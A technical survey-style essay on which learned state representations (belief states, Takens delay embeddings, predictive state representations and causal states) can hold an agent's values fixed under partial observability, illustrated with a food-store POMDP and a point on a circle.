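# Which learned state abstractions can carry fixed values under partial observability

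## Hidden states, and what it means for values to stay fixed

Most agents, including robots, animals and programs, can observe only part of the state of the world. Engineers and AI researchers call this partial observability. For example, a warehouse robot sees one aisle at a time, and a trading program sees prices but not the traders' plans. Such an agent has to summarise what it has seen in an internal state and act on that summary. In many modern systems, the agent learns from data how to summarise, and the summary changes as more data come in.

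Agents of this kind also have values in a thin, technical sense, meaning a reward or utility function that assigns each situation a number for how good it is. *Values*, an entry in a wiki on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they work), argues that an agent's values must ultimately be defined over the states of its world model, the learned model that predicts what follows from actions. But world models change as the agent learns, and some changes make the old values meaningless. The entry calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or variables a model uses to describe the world.

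Researchers do not yet know which learned summaries could hold values steady through such changes. Here, "carrier" means the kind of internal state over which values are defined. Researchers have proposed states rebuilt from past observations, predictions of future observations, states grouped by how they behave, the internal variables of trained world models, and variables that every adequate model must share. Others argue that any carrier also needs a rule for translating values each time the model changes.

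Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, has mostly not needed to ask how an agent's values stay fixed. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, describes the usual setup, in which the environment supplies an observation and a reward at each step and the agent responds with an action. The agent never has to work out from its own model what counts as good. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly wants abstractions that preserve near-optimal behaviour, that an agent can learn efficiently, and that cut planning or learning time, but does not list keeping values fixed as a requirement. That omission seems reasonable as long as something outside the agent keeps supplying the reward, but much less so once the agent has to evaluate situations itself.

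### Histories, belief states and abstractions

The standard mathematical model of partial observability is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward for each action in each state, and two sets of probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agent then receives observation o. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier states.

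In a small example, the food in a food store is either sound or spoiled, and the agent cannot see which. A lamp on the door shows green with probability 0.8 if the food is sound and 0.3 if it is spoiled; otherwise it shows red. At each step, sound food spoils with probability 0.1, and spoiled food never recovers. Each step is worth 1 if the food is sound and 0 if it is spoiled. The only action is to wait, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

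The agent's history is the sequence of its past actions and observations, here just a string of lamp colours. Its belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states, given that history. With two hidden states a single number b, the chance that the food is sound, describes the whole distribution. When the agent takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

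b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief one step forward through the dynamics. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely that state makes the new observation. The denominator rescales the weighted values so they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent starts at even odds and sees a green lamp before any time has passed. Sound food gets weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and spoiled food gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the belief that the food is sound becomes 0.40 ÷ 0.55 = 0.727. One step later, before the next reading, it drops to 0.727 × 0.9 = 0.655. A second green lamp then raises it to 0.835. If the first lamp had been red, the belief after it would have been 0.222.

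A belief state computed this way is a sufficient statistic. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, once the agent has it, more detail about past readings would add no information about the present state of the world. The single most likely state would be a poorer summary. Their example is a robot in an office building that is almost sure it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Its best move may be to go and read a sign, but a summary that kept only "fourth floor" would leave out the uncertainty that makes the sign worth reading. In practice, exact beliefs usually take too much computation. *Belief Memory* (2026) treats the external memories of AI agents, which store condensed notes on past interactions for later retrieval, as approximations to a belief state that the agent cannot compute in full.

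The belief state is one example of a state abstraction, a rule that maps histories or states to a smaller set of internal states. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a state as "simply a label for some features" of the history. A designer can write the rule by hand, or a neural network can learn it. When a network learns the rule, the internal states consist of latents, which are variables inside a model that are not observed.

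*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) orders three common kinds of abstraction by how much they discard. The finest kind, which includes belief states, keeps enough to predict the reward and the next observation. A coarser kind keeps enough to predict the reward and its own next state. The coarsest keeps only what bears on the best achievable future reward. An abstraction that meets a finer condition also meets the coarser ones, but the reverse is not always true. If food were worth nothing to the agent, an abstraction with one state for all histories would meet both coarser conditions, but the finest kind would still have to track b to predict the lamp.

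### Values and the value function

The literature uses "value" for two things that behave differently when the world changes. One is the standard itself, which in the food store assigns 1 to sound food and 0 to spoiled food. The other is the value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect to collect from a state onwards. In the formulation of Kaelbling and colleagues, the value function at a state is the immediate reward plus the average of the value function over possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities and multiplied by a discount factor.

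Sound food has a 0.9 chance of staying sound at each step. With a discount of 0.9, its value function V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 1 ÷ 0.19, or 5.26. The value function of spoiled food is 0, so an agent with belief b that the food is sound can expect 5.26 × b. That comes to 3.83 just after the first green lamp and 3.44 a step later.

If the cooling fails and food spoils with chance 0.2 per step, the same calculation gives a value of 1 ÷ 0.28, or 3.57, for a store known to be sound, and the value of the store behind a first green lamp falls from 3.83 to 2.60. An agent that kept its old value function would turn down an offer of 3 units of reward for that store and be worse off. Sound food is still worth 1 per step, so the agent's values can stay fixed, but its value function has to change with the dynamics. This is awkward for an agent that learns to predict future reward directly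 from its history, with no separate model, because the value function it stores already combines the values and the dynamics.

Planning over beliefs also requires a reward for belief states. Kaelbling and colleagues use the average of the reward over hidden states, weighted by the belief. They concede that the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states", but argue that a correct model makes the belief equal to the true chances, so the reward on beliefs is the true expected reward. With a learned model, this argument holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. For example, if the agent wrongly learns that spoiled food gives a green lamp with chance 0.01, its belief after one green lamp from even odds is 0.988, and its reward for that step is also 0.988, while the true average is 0.727.

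### When values count as fixed

Values stay fixed, in the sense used from here on, if they give the same verdict on the same situation after each of these changes:

- (a) the agent retrains its model, on new data or merely from a new random starting point;
- (b) the agent refines its model, so that the new one draws distinctions the old one lacked;
- (c) the agent's sensors change, or its policy does (the rule by which it chooses actions).

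A situation here is a condition of the world, such as this store with spoiled food in it, not the agent's information about the store. Without that distinction, ordinary learning would count as failure. If better data show that spoiled food gives a green lamp half the time, the agent's belief that the food is sound after a first green lamp drops from 0.727 to 0.615. The expected worth of that step drops too, as it should, but the verdict on sound food stays at 1. The agent cannot run the test on itself, because it cannot tell for certain when two occasions present the same situation. Someone has to open the store and check the food, or build a simulation and record its hidden states.

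It is easy to misjudge whether values have stayed fixed when a new model refines the old one. Suppose the new model divides sound food into fresh and stale. The old values gave all sound food 1, including stale food, so fixed values must still give stale food 1. A designer who lowers the value of stale food to 0.6 may be right to do so, but has changed the values. A change of policy also matters, because it changes the data. An agent that begins to visit the store only on hot days collects different histories, and an abstraction learned from them may group situations differently.

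Passing the test does not make values good. Values that reward spoilage could pass it perfectly.

### Residual ambiguity

Retraining is a threat to fixed values because training rarely determines a model's internal states uniquely. A learner has to match certain quantities, such as the probability of every lamp sequence. The residual ambiguity is the set of changes to the internal state that leave those quantities unchanged.

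The simplest such change in the food store is a swap of labels. One training run produces a model in which state 1 behaves like sound food and state 2 like spoiled food. Another run, from a different random start, produces the reverse. Any given lamp sequence has the same probability under both models, so no amount of lamp data favours either. Suppose the values assign 1 to state 1 and 0 to state 2. After one green lamp, the expected worth of the current step is 0.727 under the first model and 0.273 under the second.

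A utility function U on internal states z is therefore safe only if U(g(z)) = U(z) for every change g within the residual ambiguity. Otherwise, the utility it assigns depends on an accident of training. This condition is far from sufficient. For instance, the larger of b and 1 − b is unchanged by the swap, but it measures how certain the agent is, so it equals 1 even when the agent is certain that the store has spoiled.

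Swaps are the mildest case. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) shows that many different world models can generate the same statistical relation between an agent's actions and the outcomes it receives. A model of the store could contain two copies of "sound" with the same lamp and spoilage probabilities. Values that treated the copies differently would depend on a distinction that no reading could reveal. The remaining ambiguity depends on what the learner must match. If it must also predict a reward of 1 for sound food, the swap becomes detectable, but the model can still contain both copies.

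Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed the same reasoning for a related problem, in which the agent sees the states but must learn the reward function. They write f for the map from a reward function to the data it would produce, and g for the map to whatever the user wants to compute from it. The ambiguity in the data is harmless exactly when any two reward functions with the same value under f also have the same value under g. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which restates the framework, notes that it describes learning in the limit of infinite data, so gathering more of the same data would not remove the ambiguity.

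Skalse and colleagues' result on transfer shows why the test has to cover changes as well as present behaviour. Suppose reward A is 1 for every step that begins with sound food, while reward B is 0 if the food then stays sound and 10 if it spoils. With a spoilage chance of 0.1, B averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as A, so data that reveal only expected future reward cannot distinguish the two. If a freezer then stops all spoilage, A still gives 1 per step, but B gives 0. The old data are compatible with any reward L per step under the freezer, because we can set the reward for staying sound to L and the reward for spoiling to 10 − 9L. They prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function that fits such data perfectly can have any expected reward.

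The theorem requires that rewards can depend on the next state. This particular ambiguity disappears when rewards depend only on the current state and action, which is some reason to prefer values of that form. The warning still applies to learned states, because an ambiguity that makes no difference under the current dynamics may determine the verdict once the dynamics change.

### Where the obvious carriers fail

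The last observation is the simplest state to attach values to, but it confuses different situations. After green, green, green the belief that the food is sound is 0.89, while after red, red, green it is 0.15. Values on the lamp colour cannot separate these histories, because both end in green. In other tasks the last observation holds no relevant information. Langdon, Song and Niv, in *Uncovering the ‘state’*, describe an experiment in which a coloured light tells an animal whether pressing a lever will bring a reward. The light is gone by the time the lever appears, so whether the animal should press depends on something it can no longer see. Values on observations are at least coherent. *Values* accepts this because every world model must ultimately be checked against observations, but it calls such values "fairly impoverished". They also fail part (c) of the test, since values on lamp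 colours no longer apply if an odour sensor replaces the lamp.

Keeping the whole history avoids the confusion because it discards nothing, and Rosas and colleagues prove that the full history always works as the state of a world model. But, as Hutter puts it, "no history ever repeats". Twenty lamp readings already allow 1,048,576 histories, and the agent passes through each at most once. Langdon and colleagues point out that if every occasion is its own state, nothing learned about past states can guide a later decision. Similarly, "the same verdict on the same situation" means nothing until a rule specifies which histories count as the same situation, and such a rule is a state abstraction. A new sensor also changes the set of possible observations, so a table of old verdicts has no entries for the new histories.

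The belief state does better than either. It separates the two green lamps, lets different histories lead to the same state, and survives a change of sensor. The odour sensor brings new observation probabilities, but the hidden states are still sound and spoiled, worth 1 and 0. The belief state's weakness is that it depends on a list of hidden states. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model with every state enumerated. *Predictive Representations of State* describes the POMDP approach as one that "hypothesizes a structure for generating observations", and the beliefs are about that hypothesized structure. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) explains that with n discrete hidden states, beliefs fill a space of n − 1 dimensions. Two states give a line segment and three give a triangle, so a function defined on the segment would have to be extended to cover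 the triangle.

Updating cannot add a state that the model lacks, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the states already in the model. Suppose the food has frozen solid, a condition the two-state model lacks, and frozen food gives a green lamp with probability 0.55. As the agent keeps updating, its belief that the food is sound drifts towards 0, even though nothing in the store changes. This happens because red lamps count slightly more against soundness than green lamps count for it, and because the model expects some spoilage at every step. The agent then assigns frozen food the value of spoiled food, though nobody decided that frozen food was spoiled.

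A small literature on unawareness studies agents whose list of states grows. When a new variable turns up, *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) discards the old data but keeps the relative probabilities learned from them as a starting point for the enlarged model, so knowledge of the dynamics can partly carry over. Values are harder to carry over, since lamp readings contain no information about how much frozen food should count. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) assumes that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is more valuable than the average known one. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014), the decision maker starts out aware of only some of the states, but the reward function covers all of them from the outset, so whoever specified it needed the full list that the agent lacks.

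## Values on a state rebuilt from past readings

Unlike the belief state, delay embedding does not need someone to supply a list of hidden states. In this technique from the study of dynamical systems (systems whose state changes by a fixed rule), the agent puts its last few readings into a vector and treats that vector as the state. Under the right conditions, every hidden state has its own vector, so a designer can assign to the vectors any values they could have assigned to the hidden states.

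### Takens' theorem

In 1981 Takens, in *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence*, proved the theorem that supplies those conditions. The state x moves through a smooth, compact space of d dimensions, where "compact" means bounded and with no missing edges, like a circle or the surface of a ball. A smooth, reversible rule f takes each state to the next, with no randomness. A sensor returns one number, h(x), which varies smoothly with the state. The delay vector of length k lists the current reading and the k − 1 before it:

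Φ(xₜ) = (h(xₜ), h(xₜ₋₁), …, h(xₜ₋ₖ₊₁))

If k is at least 2d + 1, then for generic f and h the map Φ is an embedding, meaning that different states give different vectors and that moving the state in any direction changes the vector at a nonzero rate. "Generic" means that a pair f and h that works still works after any small enough change, and that a pair that fails can be made to work by an arbitrarily small change.

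The proof works by counting dimensions. Two different states share a delay vector only if k equations hold at once, one for each reading. Pairs of states form a space of 2d dimensions, and each independent equation normally removes one of them, so 2d + 1 equations normally leave no such pairs. For example, a closed curve on a sheet of paper may cross itself, and a small nudge only moves the crossing, but in three dimensions a small nudge separates the strands.

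Stark (1999), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing*, gives a full proof and shows that the counting argument can fail when the system repeats itself, because the equations are then not independent. At a resting point, for example, all k readings are the same number. The theorem therefore requires that there be finitely many short cycles, each with distinct eigenvalues (the factors by which one pass around the cycle stretches or shrinks each direction). This condition is close to necessary, since Stark proves that no sensor gives an embedding if two independent directions at a resting point have the same eigenvalue.

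Many systems have a huge number of variables but settle onto a much smaller set of states, called an attractor, which may be a fractal. In 1991 Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli extended the theorem to this case. The window needs more readings than twice the attractor's fractal dimension, however many variables the whole system has, and almost every smooth sensor will work. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model that is a standard example of chaos, has an attractor of dimension about 2.06, so five readings are enough. The guarantee covers only states on the attractor, so a designer who cares about a fire that has never happened has no assurance about its delay vector.

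Where the conditions hold, the delay vector does well on much of the test for fixed values. The raw window is not trained, so retraining cannot rearrange it. Lengthening the window refines the state without changing old evaluations, because every longer window contains the shorter one, and the agent can keep applying the old values to that part. A new sensor does not necessarily make the old values unusable. If both sensors give embeddings, each old vector corresponds to exactly one new vector, and an agent that runs both sensors side by side for a while can learn the correspondence.

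### A point on a circle

Suppose a point moves anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1, turning by a fixed angle w at each step. The sensor shows only its horizontal position, cos θ. A single reading cannot separate the upper half of the circle from the lower, because θ and −θ have the same cosine. Two readings can. Write y₁ = cos θ for the current reading and y₂ = cos(θ − w) for the previous one. Since cos(θ − w) = cos θ cos w + sin θ sin w, the height of the point is

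sin θ = (y₂ − y₁ cos w) ÷ sin w

With w = 0.1 radians and readings of 0.8776 now and 0.9211 before, the formula gives a height of 0.48. A designer who prefers the upper half can assign 1 when the formula gives a positive number and 0 otherwise, and the agent can apply this rule without seeing the height. Two readings are enough here, although the theorem requires three to cover every typical sensor. The formula fails if the point makes exactly half a turn per step, because the previous reading is then the current one with its sign changed.

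If the rotation reverses, the previous angle becomes θ + w, the previous reading becomes cos θ cos w − sin θ sin w, and the same formula returns −sin θ. The agent then assigns 1 to the lower half and 0 to the upper. An agent that observed the reversal might notice the readings repeating in reverse order, but the windows it records afterwards look exactly like the old ones, because a point at θ turning anticlockwise and a point at −θ turning clockwise always give the same readings.

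This is worse than a change in the value function, because the same situation now gets the opposite evaluation. The step that computes the state from past readings has the old dynamics built into it.

### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

In delay coordinates, one step of the system slides the window along by one reading. Stark shows that this sliding is the original dynamics under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The reconstruction therefore preserves the system's resting points and cycles, the eigenvalues at each, the attractor's dimension and the rates at which nearby trajectories separate.

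Observation identifies the hidden state only "up to a smooth, invertible change of coordinates" (*State-Space Reconstruction*, 2007, a notebook page on time series), which leaves this carrier with a large ambiguity. A value of 1 for being at the system's only resting point survives, since every such change maps resting points to resting points. A preference for the upper half of the circle does not, because the rotation treats all points on the circle alike. The formula for the height worked only because we added two facts that are not in the readings: the sensor shows horizontal position, and the point turns anticlockwise.

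More data of the same kind would not help the designer tell the two halves of the circle apart. *Invariant Measures for Data-Driven Dynamical System Identification* (2025) contains a theorem that if two systems have the same long-run distribution of delay vectors (how often each region of delay space occurs), their dynamics on the states they keep visiting match up to a continuous, invertible change of coordinates. On the circle, turning by 0.1 or by 0.2 per step spreads the point evenly over all angles, but the delay vectors trace ellipses of different widths, so their distribution differs between the two speeds. Turning by 0.1 and by −0.1 gives the same ellipse with the same distribution, and the change of coordinates that links them is a reflection that swaps the two halves.

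The cosine is a poor sensor because it is symmetric. Young and Graham (2022), in *Deep learning delay coordinate dynamics for chaotic attractors from partial observable data*, ran into the same problem with the Lorenz system, whose equations do not change if x and y both switch sign. They trained neural networks to predict one variable from its own past. Networks given only z had a very low one-step error, yet they could not recover the full state, and their long forecasts collapsed into cycles or resting points. Networks given only x could recover the full state from three readings, and those given only y could do so from four. So a state can be excellent for predicting the next reading and still be useless to an agent that cares about the sign of x. Duan, Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, remark that researchers rarely check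 whether a given delay map is an embedding.

### Distances and reading errors

An embedding may stretch parts of the state space and squeeze others. Suppose w = 0.1 and a designer wants the point on the circle to be near a target at angle 0.8. The state at angle 1.4 is 0.59 from the target in a straight line, and the state at angle 0 is 0.78 away. In delay space, the distances are 0.72 and 0.38, respectively, so an agent that measured nearness there would prefer the state at angle 0, even though that state is farther from the target.

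Stretching also magnifies errors, because successive readings are nearly equal and the height depends on the small difference between them. If each reading may be off by e, the computed height may be off by e × (1 + cos w) ÷ sin w, which is about 20e at w = 0.1. Readings accurate to 0.05 could then put the height off by 1, the radius of the circle.

In *Stabilizing Embedology*, Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2016) worked out when a delay map avoids this. They divide the squared distance between two delay vectors by k times the squared distance between the two states, and require the ratio to stay between two positive constants for every pair of states. The closer the constants are to each other, the better the map preserves relative distances. For the circle with two readings at w = 0.1, the ratio runs from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a factor of about 400 in squared distance, or 20 in distance. With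 63 readings, roughly one full turn, it stays between 0.498 and 0.502. Two readings a quarter-turn apart do just as well, and the previous reading then equals the height.

Their theorem shows that such a map is likely for sensors drawn at random from a rich family, once the stable rank is large enough relative to the attractor's dimension. The stable rank reflects how well the readings, taken together, distinguish states. It grows with the length of the window in a fairly predictable system, but soon levels off in a very unpredictable one, where further readings stop helping. The remedy is therefore weakest in chaotic systems, where it is most needed. It also doesn't correct the reversed rotation, because a mirror image preserves every distance.

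### Delay embeddings inside neural networks

Most modern agents replace the raw window of past readings with a neural network's internal state. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) tested whether such networks rebuild hidden variables when trained only to predict the next reading. They gave the networks noisy readings of one Lorenz variable, then tried to decode the other two from the networks' internal states. The networks were either one-layer transformers, which form weighted combinations of past readings, or linear recurrent units, which update a running state with each reading.

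The recurrent networks and the transformers both learned a usable embedding. The recurrent networks had a better one even before training and predicted slightly better after it, while the transformers started far behind and gradually narrowed the gap. Across networks, prediction accuracy correlated with how well a decoder recovered the hidden variables, at 0.76 for a nonlinear decoder and 0.56 for a linear one. This is encouraging because it means ordinary training pushes networks towards the state a designer might want to value.

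The internal states still had different shapes. Ostrow and colleagues compared a recurrent network and a transformer that predicted a noiseless series equally well. By one measure of effective dimension the first network's internal states scored 1.29, the second's 2.47 and the true attractor about 1.93. A utility function fitted to one network's internal states would make no sense on the other's. Training a network on top of the window thus gives up the window's best feature, which was that retraining could not move it. (How far training data can pin down internal states in general is a question for later.)

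A later paper, *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (Ng and Kutz, 2026), begins to explain when networks manage this. It studies networks that multiply their old state by a matrix W and add the new reading. It proves that a stack of successive network states embeds the hidden system if the window of readings already does and W meets certain conditions, which any symmetric matrix satisfies. If W also never stretches a vector, the paper's bound on how much the network distorts the embedding does not grow with the length of the window. The network cannot make up for a bad sensor, because it only preserves an embedding that the readings already provide.

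The circle shows a limitation of transformers. The next reading is 2y₁ cos w − y₂, so at w = 0.1 the prediction needs a weight of 1.99 on the current reading and −1 on the previous one. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, point out that the weights in a single attention layer are never negative and add up to 1. Attention alone therefore cannot produce weights of mixed sign, and its forecasts are too smooth. When the researchers added the usual nonlinear output layer and gave the network only partial observations of a nonlinear system, attention behaved like a delay embedding that adapts to its input, provided the window and the internal state were large enough.

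Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, took the adaptation further by training small two-layer transformers on one system and testing them on forecasting another without retraining. The number of past readings the forecasts depended on grew linearly with the dimension of the new system's attractor, as Takens' theorem would suggest. This is impressive, but it is awkward for fixed values because such a network works out a new state space from the readings it is given. A utility function attached to its internal states would therefore change meaning even without retraining.

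### Actions that drive the system

The systems in these experiments run by themselves, but an agent acts on its world, and Takens' theorem does not cover systems driven by an outside force. Stark explains why counting the force as part of the state does not fix this. The theorem would then apply to "typical" sensors of the enlarged system, which respond directly to the force as well as to the thing it pushes. A sensor that measures a pendulum's position does not respond directly to the force, so it may be one of the exceptions.

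Stark therefore proved two new theorems for a system of d dimensions driven by another of n dimensions. If the driver's state is unknown, 2(d + n) + 1 readings typically recover both systems. If it is known, 2d + 1 readings recover the driven system, with a separate embedding for each state of the driver. With d = 2 and n = 3, the first case takes eleven readings and the second takes five.

The second theorem suits an agent better, because the agent can record its own actions. Suppose a motor turns the point on the circle, and let a = 1 if the last step was anticlockwise and a = −1 if it was clockwise. Dividing by a sin w instead of sin w gives the correct height for both directions, so the preference for the upper half stays correct when the agent reverses the motor. The preference still inverts if somebody rewires the motor to run backwards without telling the agent.

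What past readings can recover also depends on when they are taken. *Memory in Behavioral Models as Motion on a Slow Invariant Manifold* (2026) discusses engineers who fit delay models to driven electronic devices and cite Takens where they should cite Stark. With a periodic drive, 2d + 3 readings typically recover both the state and the phase of the drive, as long as the sampling is not synchronized with the drive. Sampling once per cycle recovers the state at only one phase, so an agent that inspects its food store at the same hour every day recovers the state only at that hour.

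Neither theorem quite fits an agent. In both, the driver follows its own rule, unaffected by the system it drives, while an agent chooses its actions based on its readings. Stark thought a theorem for systems that influence each other was likely, but left it to later work. If the policy is fixed and deterministic, the agent and world together form one autonomous system, and Takens' original theorem may apply to it. The embedding is then specific to that policy. A new policy changes the dynamics and therefore the meaning of each window, which is how reversing the rotation caused problems.

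Some policies also prevent the readings from revealing the state. If the agent stops the motor, the reading stays constant, and further readings can't show whether the point is in the upper or lower half. The theorems may exclude a motor at rest as an atypical case, but an agent could easily choose to stop the motor.

### Chance

Randomness is harder to accommodate than actions. Stark, Broomhead and Davies (2003), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing*, treat noise as one more driver and prove embedding theorems for randomly driven systems. *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms*, which applies their work to heart recordings, explains that 2d + 1 readings give an embedding for almost every sequence of random shocks, but one has to know the sequence to write the embedding down. An agent can treat its own actions this way because it knows them, but it does not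 know the shocks. Muldoon, Broomhead and colleagues (1998), in *Delay embedding in the presence of dynamical noise*, give a theorem for systems that receive a random displacement at every step, but it requires several signals at once.

With one sensor and unknown shocks, no finite window of readings is exactly a state. *Stochastic embeddings of dynamical phenomena through variational autoencoders* (García, Félix and colleagues, 2020) explains that a single series of readings from a continuous random process has infinite memory, meaning that arbitrarily old readings carry some information about the future. The paper adds that this memory usually fades exponentially fast, so a long window is a good approximation.

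A short window can leave out readings that matter. In the food store, the belief that the food is sound is 0.89 after three green lamps, but only 0.20 if three red lamps came just before them. With a window of three readings, both cases are the same state and must have the same value.

In *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding*, Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues (2024) address noise by restating the theorem for probability distributions instead of states. If Φ embeds the states, it also turns each distribution over states into a distribution over delay vectors, and they prove that this map between distributions is also smooth and one-to-one. Expected utility is preserved, because the average of U over the states equals the average of U(Φ⁻¹(v)) over the delay vectors v. They also learn Φ⁻¹ from data by matching whole distributions instead of single points, which was more robust when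 the data were sparse and noisy.

Two things limit how useful this is to an agent. Training requires examples of the full state, which someone else has to provide because the agent observes only part of it. The dynamics are also still deterministic, so the theory covers uncertainty about the current state but not randomness in how the state changes.

In *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems*, Ohkubo (2026) interprets the delay vector as representing the moments (mean, spread and so on) of what comes next, given the readings, rather than a unique state. In a random system the present does not determine a single future, but the probability distribution over futures evolves by a deterministic equation. Finitely many moments of that distribution can be treated as an approximate deterministic system, to which Takens' reasoning might apply.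 Ohkubo calls this argument non-rigorous, but reaches the same view in a second way and supports it with simulations.

A few moments of a distribution may not carry enough information to define values. A mean height of 0 fits both a point known to be level with the centre of the circle and a point equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. A designer who wants the point level with the centre needs the whole distribution.

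Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield (2022), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems*, arrive at probability distributions over future readings even for deterministic systems. In their account, past readings stand in for the unmeasured variables, and the best model of the usual kind gives the expected future readings conditional on the past ones. This model may converge on the true dynamics if the spread of possible futures shrinks to zero as the record grows. In the food store the spread never reaches zero, because the lamp is random even when the food is certainly sound. A record of readings there can determine at most the probabilities of future readings, which are the starting point for the theory of predictive states.

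## Values on predictions of what would be observed

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed predictive states, internal states made up of the probabilities of future observations under possible courses of action. If values attach to these probabilities, nobody has to supply a list of hidden states, and a training run that reorders its hidden states cannot change how a situation is evaluated.

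### Tests and core tests

A test is a sequence of actions and observations that might come next, such as "press the lever, see a light, press again, see nothing". It succeeds if those observations occur when the agent takes those actions, and its prediction is the probability of success given the history. Because the test fixes the actions, the prediction does not depend on the agent's policy. Delay vectors lack this independence, since a new policy can change what a window of readings means.

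In *Predictive State Representations* (2004), Singh, James and Rudary put all the predictions into one infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix. Each row is a history, each column is a test, and each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. They regard the matrix as the system itself because any complete model must reproduce it exactly.

This is part of the matrix for the food store when the agent starts at even odds. The only action is to wait, so a test is a string of lamp colours, and each prediction refers to the moment before the next reading. The last column, which is not part of the matrix, gives the belief b that the food is sound. This is also the expected worth of the current step.

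| History | Green | Red | Green, green | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.345 | 0.500 |
| green | 0.627 | 0.373 | 0.424 | 0.655 |
| red | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.192 | 0.200 |
| green, green | 0.676 | 0.324 | 0.473 | 0.751 |

In every row, the prediction for "green, green" is 0.804 times the prediction for "green" minus 0.216 times the prediction for "red". Every other prediction is also a weighted sum of these two, with different weights for different tests, so the matrix has rank 2. "Green" and "red" can therefore serve as its core tests, the tests whose predictions make up the state. Singh and colleagues prove that a system of rank k needs exactly k core tests to express all other predictions as weighted sums of the core predictions. Littman, Sutton and Singh had already shown that k is at most the number of hidden states in the smallest POMDP for the same system.

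To update the state after action a and observation o, the agent takes the old prediction for "a, o, then t" and divides it by the old prediction for "a, o". The result is the new prediction for test t. In the food store the state is a single number p, the chance that the next lamp is green, and the update is

p′ = (1.02p − 0.216) ÷ p after a green lamp

p′ = (0.246 − 0.12p) ÷ (1 − p) after a red lamp

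Starting from 0.55, these give 0.627 and 0.4, as in the table, although the agent never computes a belief about food. Since p = 0.3 + 0.5b, the current step is worth 2p − 0.6, and a designer can give the agent that formula without mentioning sound or spoiled food.

This handles the simplest accidental changes from retraining. A model that swaps the labels of its two hidden states, or has two copies of "sound", gives the same p and so the same worth. The core tests are not unique, but that seems harmless too. If q is the prediction for "green, green", then (q − 0.09) ÷ 0.51 gives the same worth as 2p − 0.6 after every history in the food store. The two formulas differ only when the agent meets something that is neither sound nor spoiled.

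With more actions, a test can reveal a condition that the agent rarely checks. *Predictive Representations of State* describes a system whose state is one of five cells in a row. A "float" moves the state one cell left or right at random and always shows 0. A "reset" moves it to the right-hand end and shows 1 only if it was already there. As the agent floats repeatedly from that end, the chance that a reset would show 1 goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, and eventually settles at 0.2. A predictive state can track this chance, but a fixed-length window of past actions and observations can't, because the last reset may lie outside it. A designer who wants the system at the right-hand end can value the prediction for "reset, see 1", and the agent can then evaluate its position without resetting.

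### A unique minimal model

Physicists defined a similar state in computational mechanics, the study of how processes store information about their past. They group histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call each group a causal state. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) illustrates this with the Even Process, a random string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. When a run of 1s is longer than a fixed window of recent symbols, the window doesn't show whether the count so far is odd or even. But two causal states are enough: one for an even count, after which either symbol may follow, and one for an odd count, after which the next symbol must be 1.

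Histories with identical rows in the system-dynamics matrix share a causal state, and the core tests provide its coordinates. There can be infinitely many causal states. In the food store, for example, each value of p is a separate causal state, even though a single number is enough to distinguish them.

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states predict as well as any grouping of histories can, and that they are simpler than every other grouping that does so. Barnett and Crutchfield extended the construction to systems with inputs, such as an agent's actions, and called the resulting model the ε-transducer.

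Rosas and colleagues then proved a result that bears directly on retraining. However a predictive world model starts out, simplifying it by bisimulation always gives the ε-transducer, up to a relabelling of its states. A world model is predictive if its state contains no information about the future beyond what the history provides. Bisimulation merges states that match in immediate outcome and in their chances of moving to each merged group. For example, an agent whose model has two copies of "sound" holds beliefs over three states. Bisimulation merges all the beliefs that give the two copies the same combined probability, leaving the line of values of p.

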